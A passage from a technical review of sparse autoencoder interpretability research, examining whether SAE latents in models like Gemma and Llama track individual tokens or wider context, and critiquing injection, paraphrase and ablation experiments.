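The last column converts $d$ into a probability, assuming normally distributed activations with equal spread. Real activations are far from normal, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they show that a "weakly token-driven" latent may barely respond to the added tokens. The paper also requires statistical significance, but with 500 texts in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 gives a t-value of about 3.2, so any latent that meets the thresholds for $d$ also meets this requirement.

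Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations, meaning combinations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method.

| Models | Configurations | Any effect of added tokens | Large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 14 | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| Gemma-3-4B with other rankings | 2 | 95–96% | 59–65% |

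The 45 to 90 percent range that the paper's summary reports for all 22 configurations covers only the 14 main ones. In those, 44 percent of candidates on average showed a large effect, 30 percent a medium or small one, and 26 percent none. In the Gemma-2 models, hardly any candidates showed a large effect. A few words are therefore enough to strongly activate many supposed reasoning latents, but how many depends heavily on the model and its SAEs.

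The test compared changed texts with unchanged ones. It had no control that inserted three unrelated tokens, although any three stray words at the start of a text could change a latent's activation. This control matters because, in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, adding tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70 percent of the candidates. That effect was often negligible, however, since 55 of the 100 candidates there did not clearly respond to any of the eight versions.

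In the same layer, the added tokens closed only about a third of the gap between unchanged texts and real reasoning text for a typical candidate. The median activation was 26 in unchanged texts, 69 in texts with added tokens and 144 in reasoning text. The corresponding averages over all candidates were 417, 550 and 558, which would put the added tokens almost level with reasoning text, but a few latents with very large activations dominate these averages.

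### Token concentration gives a different answer

Ma and colleagues also measured token concentration, the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. Across the 14 main configurations, average concentration ranged from 0.40 to 0.71, and 30 to 78 percent of the candidates had more than half of their activation on their top 30 tokens. Concentration was lower in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B than in its early or late layers.

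Configurations with higher average concentration did not tend to have a larger share of token-driven latents. Across all 14 configurations, the correlation between average concentration and the share of latents that responded to added tokens is about −0.2. Layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B had the lowest average concentration, on s1K, yet 90 percent of its candidates responded. Layer 27 of Gemma-3-12B had the highest, on General Inquiry, and only 64 percent responded.

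The two measures can give conflicting results. A latent that fires on any of 300 mathematical words has a low concentration, but adding any three of those words to unrelated text may activate it, so low concentration is poor evidence that a latent depends on context. Conversely, a latent that fires on "the" only inside a proof has a concentration near 1, even though adding "the" to a news article would not activate it.

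### A search for counterexamples

Latents that did not respond to added tokens went on to a second test, with at most 20 latents from each configuration. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, saw the texts and tokens that activated a latent most and proposed a pattern that the latent might detect. It then wrote two kinds of text to challenge the idea that the latent detects reasoning:

- **False positives** contain the pattern but no reasoning. They count if they activate the latent at more than half of its peak on the original reasoning texts.
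- **False negatives** are paraphrases of reasoning texts that had activated the latent. They count if the activation stays below 5 percent of the peak.

Each round produced five texts of each kind, and the search ended after ten rounds or once there were at least three valid counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then classified each latent based on the results. It examined 248 latents in the 14 main configurations and 126 in the other eight, and classified none as a reasoning feature.

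In the published examples, one of these latents, in Gemma-3-4B, fires on words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step instructions, including instructions for packing china. Another fires on "to" in phrases that express a purpose or need, as in "To bake the perfect chocolate cake, I need to preheat the oven". According to Gemini, a third detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on "I". This description is probably partly wrong, because the model has no access to "need to" when it processes "I", but the latent did fire on a text about coring an apple.

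The examples also show a weakness in the injection test. One supposedly context-dependent latent fires on general nouns such as "process", "problem" and "topic". These words are common in ordinary text, so the latent's highest activation there may already have been large, leaving little room for an increase. In this study, "context-dependent" means only that the added tokens had no clear effect.

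### How much follows from zero successes

The procedure is demanding enough that a fairly good detector would usually fail. Suppose that a latent responded correctly to 90 percent of the texts written to cause errors, and that its errors were independent. Ten rounds would include 50 texts of each kind, and the latent would make at least three errors of each kind about 79 percent of the time.

But most of the latents failed much sooner. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 latents, and 75 percent of them needed no more than two. With only ten texts of each kind, a latent that was right 90 percent of the time would have had less than a 1 percent chance of failing, so the strictness of the procedure can't explain most of the failures.

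A bigger problem is that some of the counterexamples may be mislabeled. In one false positive, the writer says "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated" and then works out where to find the right pressure. Some people would call that reasoning. The false negatives have a similar problem. One latent fires on passages that plan an answer about the ethics of AI, but one of the paraphrases only states that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data. It contains no plan, so a latent that detected planning should not fire on it. Gemini both wrote and judged the texts, so a person would need to check the examples before treating every one as a failure of the latent.

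The test also covers only one latent at a time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that an SAE may split one concept among several latents, or let a specialized latent take over part of a broader one. The information may therefore be present even when a particular latent is inactive. If a paraphrase deactivated one latent for backtracking, another might have become active instead, and Ma and colleagues did not check for this. They acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents. Their 64-token texts are also too short to contain a page-long argument.

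A latent triggered by a token may represent more than that token. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained SAEs on attention heads using only prompts that implied a class of animal without naming it. It then compared the 32 latents that the class word activated most strongly with the 32 that were most often active on prompts implying that class. The two sets shared 15 latents for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. In an injection test, the word "fish" would activate many of the same latents as a description of an animal with gills. Some of the overlap may come from latents that are active on prompts about any animal, so a comparison between classes would be needed to show how specific the latents are.

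Wang and colleagues also tested latents on passages that kept the cue words but contained no reasoning. Their score, for five kinds of reasoning, is the average of the share of passages without cue words that were detected and the share of passages without reasoning that were correctly ignored. Latents from the BatchTopK SAE scored 46.6 percent and those from the Temporal SAE 25.9 percent, both below the 50 percent a latent would score by never firing. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, which reads averages over whole passages, scored 59 to 64 percent. The low scores agree with Ma and colleagues' result for SAEs that read single tokens, while the Joint-Chunk scores suggest that some latents can do better on such tests.

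### Latents that depend on earlier text

Outside reasoning, the simplest examples of latents that survive come from Bloom's layer 8 SAE. In Dooms and Wilhelm's test, 24 percent of its latents did not respond to any single token on its own, and a minority also did not respond to any of 212,000 common n-grams. The n-gram test excludes latents triggered by a frequent phrase of up to six tokens, but not those triggered by rare phrases, such as an uncommon name. A latent that never fires would also pass both tests.

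Tokenized SAEs supply the token separately, so their latents show more of what remains once token identity is accounted for. Dooms and Wilhelm sorted 26 latents from one such SAE for layer 8 by reading the texts that activate them.

| What the latent responds to | Latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a word | 4 | the second token of a word |
| Bigrams and short phrases | 8 | "shown that", "found that" |
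| A short phrase near punctuation | 3 | "If" after a punctuation mark |
| A skip-gram | 2 | "to", then any token, then "and" |
| Repetition | 2 | a token that has already occurred in the text |
| The theme of a passage | 1 | the plots of movies |
| Weak or unexplained | 6 | – |

A skip-gram is a pattern with a gap in it. The skip-gram latents depend on more than the current token, but only on context up to two tokens back, so many common trigrams would activate them. Repetition latents are more general, because they depend on whether the current word has appeared before, not on which word it is. Only the repetition and theme latents, 3 of the 26, clearly go beyond short local patterns, although the sample is too small for a reliable percentage.

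One latent in the same dictionary fires only on commas inside parentheses. Its token entropy is therefore zero, but whether it fires on a given comma depends on an opening bracket that may be many words earlier. Another fires on the full names of famous people, particularly politicians. Dooms and Wilhelm chose these examples by hand and identified their triggers by reading, without testing each one separately. The evidence that such latents respond to more than tokens comes from the dictionary as a whole, in which few latents responded strongly to any token on its own.

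Some latents for personality traits have passed a paraphrase test. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected latents for five traits, using 500 pairs of texts for each, and repeated the selection after a language model had paraphrased all the texts. A latent for conscientiousness was active in 349 of the 500 texts that showed the trait and in 20 of the 500 that didn't. The latent for openness distinguished the two groups less well, activating in 208 and 113 texts respectively. All five latents still met the selection criteria, so they do not depend on the exact wording. But unlike the paraphrases in the reasoning study, these were not written to defeat particular latents. Paraphrased texts about conscientious people may still use related words such as "careful" and "organized", so a latent that responds to that group of words could pass.

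### Dense latents

Some latents are active too often for any single token to explain them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies "dense" latents, meaning those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. The most common English word, "the", makes up only around 5 percent of ordinary text, so a dense latent must respond to many tokens, to something in the context, or to both.

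Researchers had suspected that dense latents were by-products of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and identified the subspace spanned by the decoder vectors of its dense latents. They removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents appeared again. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

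Dense latents reflect something in the activations, since training did not create new ones when that part of the activations was missing. The experiment doesn't show that the model learned this part from text, because a transformer with random weights could also have directions that are active on most tokens.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that one is active when the activation lies on one side of a line and its partner when it lies on the other. Sun and colleagues measure this by comparing the encoder rows $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$ of different latents:

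$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

If both similarities are −0.97, the score is 0.94. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens score above 0.9. Someone who interprets the two latents of a pair separately may miss that they represent the positive and negative sides of one quantity.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma-2-2B into six types, using an automatic test for each.

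| Type | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10; text: all layers |
| Meaningful word | AUROC above 0.75 for predicting activity from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes in the generated text go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
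| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder row lies in directions with little direct effect on the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most begin with the same letter | Last layer |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | Many layers |

Not all of these are context latents. Meaningful-word latents respond to a very large group of tokens, and the token alone is usually enough to tell whether a word is a noun or an article. Alphabet latents concern the next token, which may be partly predictable from the current one. The six types together cover fewer than half of the dense latents, and some latents fit two types.

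Dense latents make up a tiny share of the dictionary but a larger share of active latents. Sun and colleagues found 21 dense alphabet latents in layer 25, which they report as 20 percent of all dense latents there. That implies about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.6 percent. Each is active on at least a tenth of all tokens, so on average more than ten are active per token.

### Position and topic

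The evidence that latents depend on something other than the token is clearest for position latents. Sun and colleagues took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured how far the residual stream pointed in each latent's decoder direction. They compared this with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the text. As a control, they added line breaks within paragraphs. In their published example, a paragraph latent did not respond to these, which suggests it tracks real paragraphs and not the line-break token.

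The cutoff is lenient, since a rank correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Position could also influence activations without any learning. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, even when all weights are random. In models without one, an attention layer with random weights still averages over more tokens later in a text, which tends to make the averaged vector shorter. Sun and colleagues tested trained models, so it remains open how many of these latents a random transformer would have.

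Context-binding latents seem to follow the current topic, but the topic differs from text to text. In one article, one latent of a pair in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same pair was active on healthcare and on a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair works like a register, a storage place whose content changes.

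To test this, they pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's passages the continuation resembled. For the pairs that passed, more than three quarters of the changed judgments went in the intended direction, and a push with no consistent effect should produce about half. When the judge compared the continuations with passages from other texts, 53 to 80 percent of its judgments were "unclear", up from at most 5 percent. This fits the register idea, but a continuation will usually resemble its own text more than an unrelated one, so the direction of the changes is better evidence. Sun and colleagues do not rule out that these latents have a fixed meaning that is hard to put into words.

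### Classifying one latent

Five tests in sequence can narrow down what a latent detects, though no single test separates token latents from context latents. Suppose a latent has the label "backtracking" because its strongest activation, 12, is on " wait" in a math solution where the author notices a mistake. The numbers in this example are invented.

The latent's strongest response to any token on its own is 3, for " wait", so no token alone explains its peak of 12. A response near 12 would have shown that the token is sufficient, though context could still have reduced the activation elsewhere. This test does not cover phrases, and it can mislead for position latents, because a latent for the start of a text would respond to every lone token and a latent for later positions would respond to none.

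With only the last two tokens, " but wait", the latent's activation is 5. Reaching 90 percent of the peak takes the last 40 tokens, so a short n-gram is not the full explanation for this text. This does not show what in the earlier text matters, and cutting the text also changes the token's position. To test the effect of position, the researcher replaces the earlier text with a recipe of the same length. The activation falls to 4, so the change in position does not explain the drop. Repeating the test on other texts would show whether the latent has other triggers.

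**Injection.** Adding " but wait" to 500 ordinary texts raises the average highest activation from 0.4 to 1.0. With a standard deviation of 2, Cohen's $d$ is 0.3, a weak effect. Adding two unrelated tokens has almost no effect. The researcher also adds the phrase to mathematical texts in which nobody corrects a mistake. There the average rises from 1 to 9, and with a standard deviation of 4, $d$ is 2. The latent seems to need the phrase and a mathematical setting, but no backtracking. An injection test on ordinary texts alone would have missed this and left the label looking plausible.

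In a paraphrase test, the researcher rewrites 50 solutions so that each solution's author still notices a mistake but never writes "wait", and a person checks that the backtracking is still there. In 46 of the rewrites, the latent's activation stays below 1. It reaches 8 in a word problem about how long two trains wait at a station. The label "backtracking" is therefore wrong. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a lexical feature "need not survive word substitution", so the result does not count against the description "'wait' in mathematical text". If the latent had stayed active on the paraphrases, it might still have relied on a cue that they all kept.

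To compare the latent with those of a random transformer, the researcher redraws the model's weights at random and trains an SAE of the same size on the same text. Decoder vectors are not comparable between the two models, so the researcher looks for the latent with the most similar activations. The best match fires on " wait" with an average strength of about 3 in both mathematical and other texts. In the trained model, the average on that token is 9 in mathematical texts and 1 in others. A response to the word can therefore arise without training the transformer, but the dependence on mathematics did not appear in this random model. It might appear with other random weights or a larger dictionary, because random attention also mixes in some information about nearby words, which are distinctive in mathematical text. Several random models would make the comparison more reliable.

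## Does the model use its token latents?

A random transformer can help show whether a latent's trigger came from training, but not whether the trained model uses the latent. When Cho and colleagues removed thousands of latents tied to single tokens, the model's score for the token usually fell. This is weaker evidence of use than it seems, because in some of the models the selection method almost guarantees a lower score. Experiments on what the model predicts after the token give better evidence.

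### Removing one latent at a time

Cho and colleagues chose the latents with their decoder method, which selects decoder vectors that match one token's embedding clearly better than any other, with a cosine similarity above 0.2. They then ran each model on 4,096 texts of 128 tokens. Wherever a chosen latent $j$ was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and let the remaining layers run:

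$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

This procedure, zero-ablation, has the same effect as setting the latent to zero and changing nothing else. The damage is the change in the logit of the latent's token $v$, averaged over all positions where the latent was active:

$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{logit}_v(x') - \text{logit}_v(x) \;\middle|\; z_j > 0\,\right]$$

The controls were other latents from the same SAE with similar average activations. In 178 of 208 layers, removing the token latents lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did.

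| Model | SAEs | Same matrix for input and output | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Token stays within twice its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | yes | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | yes | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | yes | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | yes | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
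| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | yes | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | no | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama Scope | no | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Most of these effects are tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.002 lowers the token's odds by 0.2 percent, and a change of −0.027 lowers them by 2.7 percent. The typical removal makes a large difference only in Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowers the odds by 31 percent. The averages are larger in size than the medians because a minority of latents have much stronger effects.

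### The token's own logit is an odd thing to measure

Because logits score possible next tokens, the test for a latent that fires on " file" measures how strongly the model predicts a second " file" immediately after the first. Text rarely repeats a word like that, so this score could fall somewhat without the model's predictions getting any worse.

A model may use the current token to lower that token's logit, as Meta's OPT model does with its " title" neuron. Removing that neuron should raise the logit for "title", which under this test would be evidence that the model doesn't use the neuron. A latent can also mainly affect a different token, as the apostrophe latent of Cunningham and colleagues affects the "s" that follows.

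Some of the chosen latents seem to fire just before their token instead of on it. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues assign one latent to the token "al", but its Neuronpedia explanation is "the word et". It presumably fires on "et" in citations and predicts "al". When its removal lowers the logit for "al", the model loses a correct prediction. The model clearly uses this latent, but the latent tracks the next token, so it is not a token latent in the usual sense.

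Such latents are probably common in later layers. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave two scores to 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A latent's input score is high if its decoder vector promotes the same tokens that activate it. Its output score is high if strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce the promoted tokens after a neutral prompt. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. A search for decoder vectors that resemble token embeddings may therefore find latents for the current token in early layers and for the next token in late ones.

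### How much of the effect is mechanical?

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the subtracted vector stays missing all the way to the output unless a later layer compensates for it. The direct effect on the logit is approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = -\frac{z_j \,\lVert d_j \rVert\, \lVert u_v \rVert \cos(d_j, u_v)}{\sigma}$$

where $u_v$ is the output vector for token $v$ and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the final normalization scales the stream down.

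Some models have tied weights, meaning they use the same matrix to look up embeddings and to compute logits. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that Gemma-2 does this and Llama-3.1-8B does not. In a tied model, $u_v$ is the embedding of $v$, and Cho and colleagues selected latents for their similarity to that embedding. The direct effect is therefore negative for every latent they chose, whether or not any later layer uses it.

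A random direction of the same length is a weak baseline. In Gemma-2-2B, its cosine similarity to the token's vector is typically about ±0.02. Its direct effect on the token's logit would usually be a tenth or less of a token latent's, and would be negative half the time. In a tied model, token latents will therefore almost certainly differ significantly from random directions.

Weight tying may also affect which latents the method finds. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that tied matrices resemble the output matrices of comparable untied models more than those models' input matrices (*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*). A decoder vector close to an embedding in Gemma is therefore close to a direction that training has shaped mainly for predicting tokens.

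Tying can't be the whole explanation, because the effect is significant in 59 of the 64 layers (92%) from the two untied models, compared with 119 of the 144 layers (83%) from the Gemma models. Liu and Deng also found that hardly any decoder vectors in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B promote a coherent group of tokens, so the direct effect should be small there. Yet the average logit falls furthest at layer 1, by 1.83. Later layers probably cause most of that drop by responding to the missing vector.

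Cho and colleagues tested the role of geometry by comparing each token latent with the five other latents whose similarity to the same embedding was closest to its own. The token latents had a larger effect in eight of nine layers. But the controls were poorly matched, because hardly any other latents are as similar to an embedding as token latents are. The controls' similarity was typically 0.18 lower in Gemma-2-2B and 0.51 lower in Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, at layer 1 of Llama the controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the token latents. Any vector that points roughly toward the embedding may produce a large part of the effect at that layer.

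Two other results suggest that geometry alone does not explain the damage from removing token latents. In five layers of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues found 315 controls whose similarity to the embedding was within 0.02 of a token latent's, and the median effect of removing them was close to zero. Across 2,950 control removals in that model, similarity to the embedding did not predict the damage. However, the close matches are probably mostly with the less aligned token latents. Also, if a control is inactive at the positions tested, removing it changes nothing, whatever its direction.

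A stricter control would be an artificial vector of the same length and with the same similarity $c$ to the embedding:

$$r = c\,\frac{e_v}{\lVert e_v \rVert} + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; q$$

Here $q$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to the embedding. In a tied model, removing a vector in direction $r$ has nearly the same direct effect as removing the latent, so any remaining difference would come from later layers. Cho and colleagues used only trained models, but researchers could also repeat the ablation in a tied transformer with random weights. If the logit fell there too, the latent would pass the test for necessity in a model that has learned nothing.

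### Depth and word type

In Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, removing a latent lowers its token's logit by an average of 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 in the last quarter. With Gemma Scope, the drop grows from 0.020 to 0.262. In Gemma-2-9B, the drop is largest at layer 39 of 42. One would expect this if late latents predict the next token, since their decoder vectors would then directly affect the output. Llama-3.1-8B does not follow this pattern. Its average drop peaks at 1.83 at layer 1 and never exceeds 0.56 from layer 24 onward.

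Cho and colleagues also measured how removing a latent changes the predictions read from later layers. They found that removing early latents caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption as removing late ones, and concluded that early latents anchor the layers that follow. But in a model with 26 layers, a latent in the first quarter has about seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the totals add up the changes in all those layers, this could account for most of the difference.

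The damage also varies with the kind of word:

| Kind of token | Latents | Average change in logit | Share with a change above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | 13% |

These figures combine latents from all six models, which makes them hard to interpret. Llama's tokenizer has separate tokens for numbers of up to three digits, while Gemma's splits numbers into single digits. Llama may therefore supply a large share of the number latents, and removing a latent of any kind tends to do more damage in Llama-3.1-8B. Only a comparison within one model could show that numbers matter more.

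### Differences between SAE collections

Cho and colleagues conclude that a latent's causal role depends on the collection its SAE comes from. They report that with Llama Scope, the token returns to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98 percent of the time, so other latents must be compensating for the missing one. With Gemma Scope and BatchTopK, the rate is usually only 62 to 71 percent.

The word "returns" is misleading, because they take both ranks at the layer where they remove the latent, before any later layer has run. They compute the ranks with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate residual stream, as if the model stopped there. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that this can be unreliable, because intermediate layers may represent information differently from the last one. This matters most in early layers of an untied model like Llama.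 If the current token ranks 70,000th out of 128,256 before the removal, its rank cannot double, so the test will always count it as recovered.

Llama-3.1-8B also has the highest recovery rate and by far the largest drop in the final logit. If other latents made up for the missing one, the final logit should hardly change.

According to the paper's summary, the contrast with Llama Scope holds on the same base model. But Cho and colleagues used Llama Scope only with Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the other collections only with Gemma and GPT-2. The difference could therefore come from the model, its tokenizer or its separate output matrix. Four comparisons do hold the base model fixed, all of them in Gemma models:

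| SAEs compared | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Gemma Scope, 627 matched pairs of latents | Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B | Token moves 278 and 196 ranks; recovery 68% and 66% |
| TopK and JumpReLU, 142 matched pairs | Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | Token moves 200 and 311 ranks |
| Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training | Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | Median damage 0.51 (Gemma Scope) and 2.06 on a base-2 logarithmic scale |
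| TopK with 25 to 100 active latents | Gemma-2-2B, layer 1 | Average change in logit from −0.152 (25) to −0.036 (100) |

The SAE clearly matters, but the recovery rates for BatchTopK and Gemma Scope do not differ significantly once the tokens match. Cho and colleagues infer that the activation function alone can't explain the differences, because BatchTopK does more damage than Gemma Scope, which uses JumpReLU, while plain TopK does less than JumpReLU. The TopK result depends on the measure, though, since TopK with 25 active latents does more damage than the JumpReLU SAEs in average logit change (−0.152 against about −0.04).

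The fourth comparison suggests a reason for such differences. When fewer latents are active, each carries more of the activation, so removing one takes more away. For the token "al" at layer 22, the logit falls by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK, although the model's computation is the same. Removing a single latent therefore partly measures how the SAE divides up the activation. To find out how much the model relies on a token's identity, researchers would have to remove all the latents that carry it.

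### Does the model need to know the current token?

It is more natural to look for a token latent's effects in what the model writes after the token. Arad and colleagues describe a latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 that fires on forms of "primary". Its output score is almost zero, so by that measure it has no influence on what the model writes. But when they greatly strengthened it after "She saw a", the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if it had just read "primary". Later layers evidently treated the latent as information about the current token. This is one example at an extreme strength, but a test of the logit for "primary" would miss the effect.

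Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of model weights that predict the next token from the current one alone when all other weights, apart from embeddings and normalization, are set to zero. In Pythia-1B, a set containing 0.17 percent of the weights outside the embeddings had losses that correlated at 0.96 with those of a table of bigram frequencies. Most of these weights were in the first MLP layer.

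Finding such a set is not strong evidence by itself, because the search also had some success in models with random weights. But removing the sets from trained models badly damaged their predictions, which is good evidence that the models depend on a computation that starts from token identity. It doesn't show that any particular SAE latent is part of that computation.

The next layer's attention may also use token latents. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights how strongly latents influence which positions attend to which. In an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, latents that respond to particular input tokens could reach higher attention scores than other latents. But in most layers of the Gemma models, latents associated with particular tokens tended to have lower scores than other latents.

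A token latent can affect the model's output for a reason other than the word's identity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of words. One latent at layer 3 fires on most words that start with S, but not on " short". A latent for "short" fires there instead, and removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of that latent's decoder vector and repeated the test, removing the latent no longer had this effect. The model was using the first-letter information, which the SAE had merged into a latent that looks like a plain token latent.

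The model also does not keep every token's identity. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained small classifiers to read tokens from the activations of Llama models. The classifiers did much worse at the last token of a multi-token word or name than elsewhere. Later layers can hardly rely on a token's identity where it is no longer readable. Removing a token latent should therefore do less damage at those positions, which a researcher could test directly.

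### Patterns in the data or features of the model?

Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that token latents reflect the statistics of the training text more than interesting behavior inside the model. They present this as a hypothesis and say it is unknown how important SAE latents are to the model's computation. Their frequency argument explains why " file" gets its own latent while a rarer word shares one. It does not show that the model ignores that latent's direction, because the latent copies an embedding that is part of the model. The hypothesis would lose support if removing token latents raised the model's prediction loss more than removing other latents that contribute equally to the reconstruction.

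On another view, any language model needs to represent token identity, so an SAE that finds it is correct, though the finding is unsurprising. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, calls many latents "boring" because they concern things like syntax or the specific tokens in a text, but still counts them as parts of the model's computation. The bigram experiments support this view for token identity in general. To test it for a particular latent, researchers could replace the " file" latent with the " folder" latent while the model reads " file". If the model still predicted the words that usually follow " file", later layers would not be getting the token's identity from that latent.

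Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that an SAE might faithfully describe something simple that a random transformer still does, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input. Token latents from a random model would then be accurate descriptions of a trivial computation. This idea could be impossible to refute if any consistent activation counts as computation, but the same swap would make it testable. If replacing one token's latent with another's in a random network did not give later layers roughly the activations that the second token normally produces, the latents would not describe what the network does.

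*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a more general argument about any method that fits one layer's activations without considering how the model uses them. In one example, ten neurons in a layer together approximate $x^2$. The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, but nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the others. An SAE would probably find other directions, which could look interpretable because they respond to the same inputs.

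Suppose a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with a latent for each of the four combinations needs only one active latent at a time, while an SAE with separate latents for color and shape needs two. Training for sparsity will therefore favor the four combinations, even though the model uses color and shape separately. The latent for "short" is a real example, since it combines the word with its first letter.

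The essay recommends using information from several layers, or from the weights. In the discussion of the essay, its authors agree that their argument is not conclusive. They also accept that methods spanning several layers can have the same problem, because a layer may pass on a pattern in the data without using it. One commenter proposes changing a suspected feature and checking whether the output changes as expected. The authors reply that this can show a feature has an effect, but not that it is the exact variable the model uses.

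Decomposing the weights could be a more independent check. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the 24 weight matrices of a small language model into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which remain in use. Each part reads one direction and writes another. If many such parts read the same directions as an SAE's token latents, that would be evidence against the essay's argument, at least for token latents. If they mostly read properties that many tokens share, such as a first letter or a part of speech, the essay's distinction would apply to token latents too.
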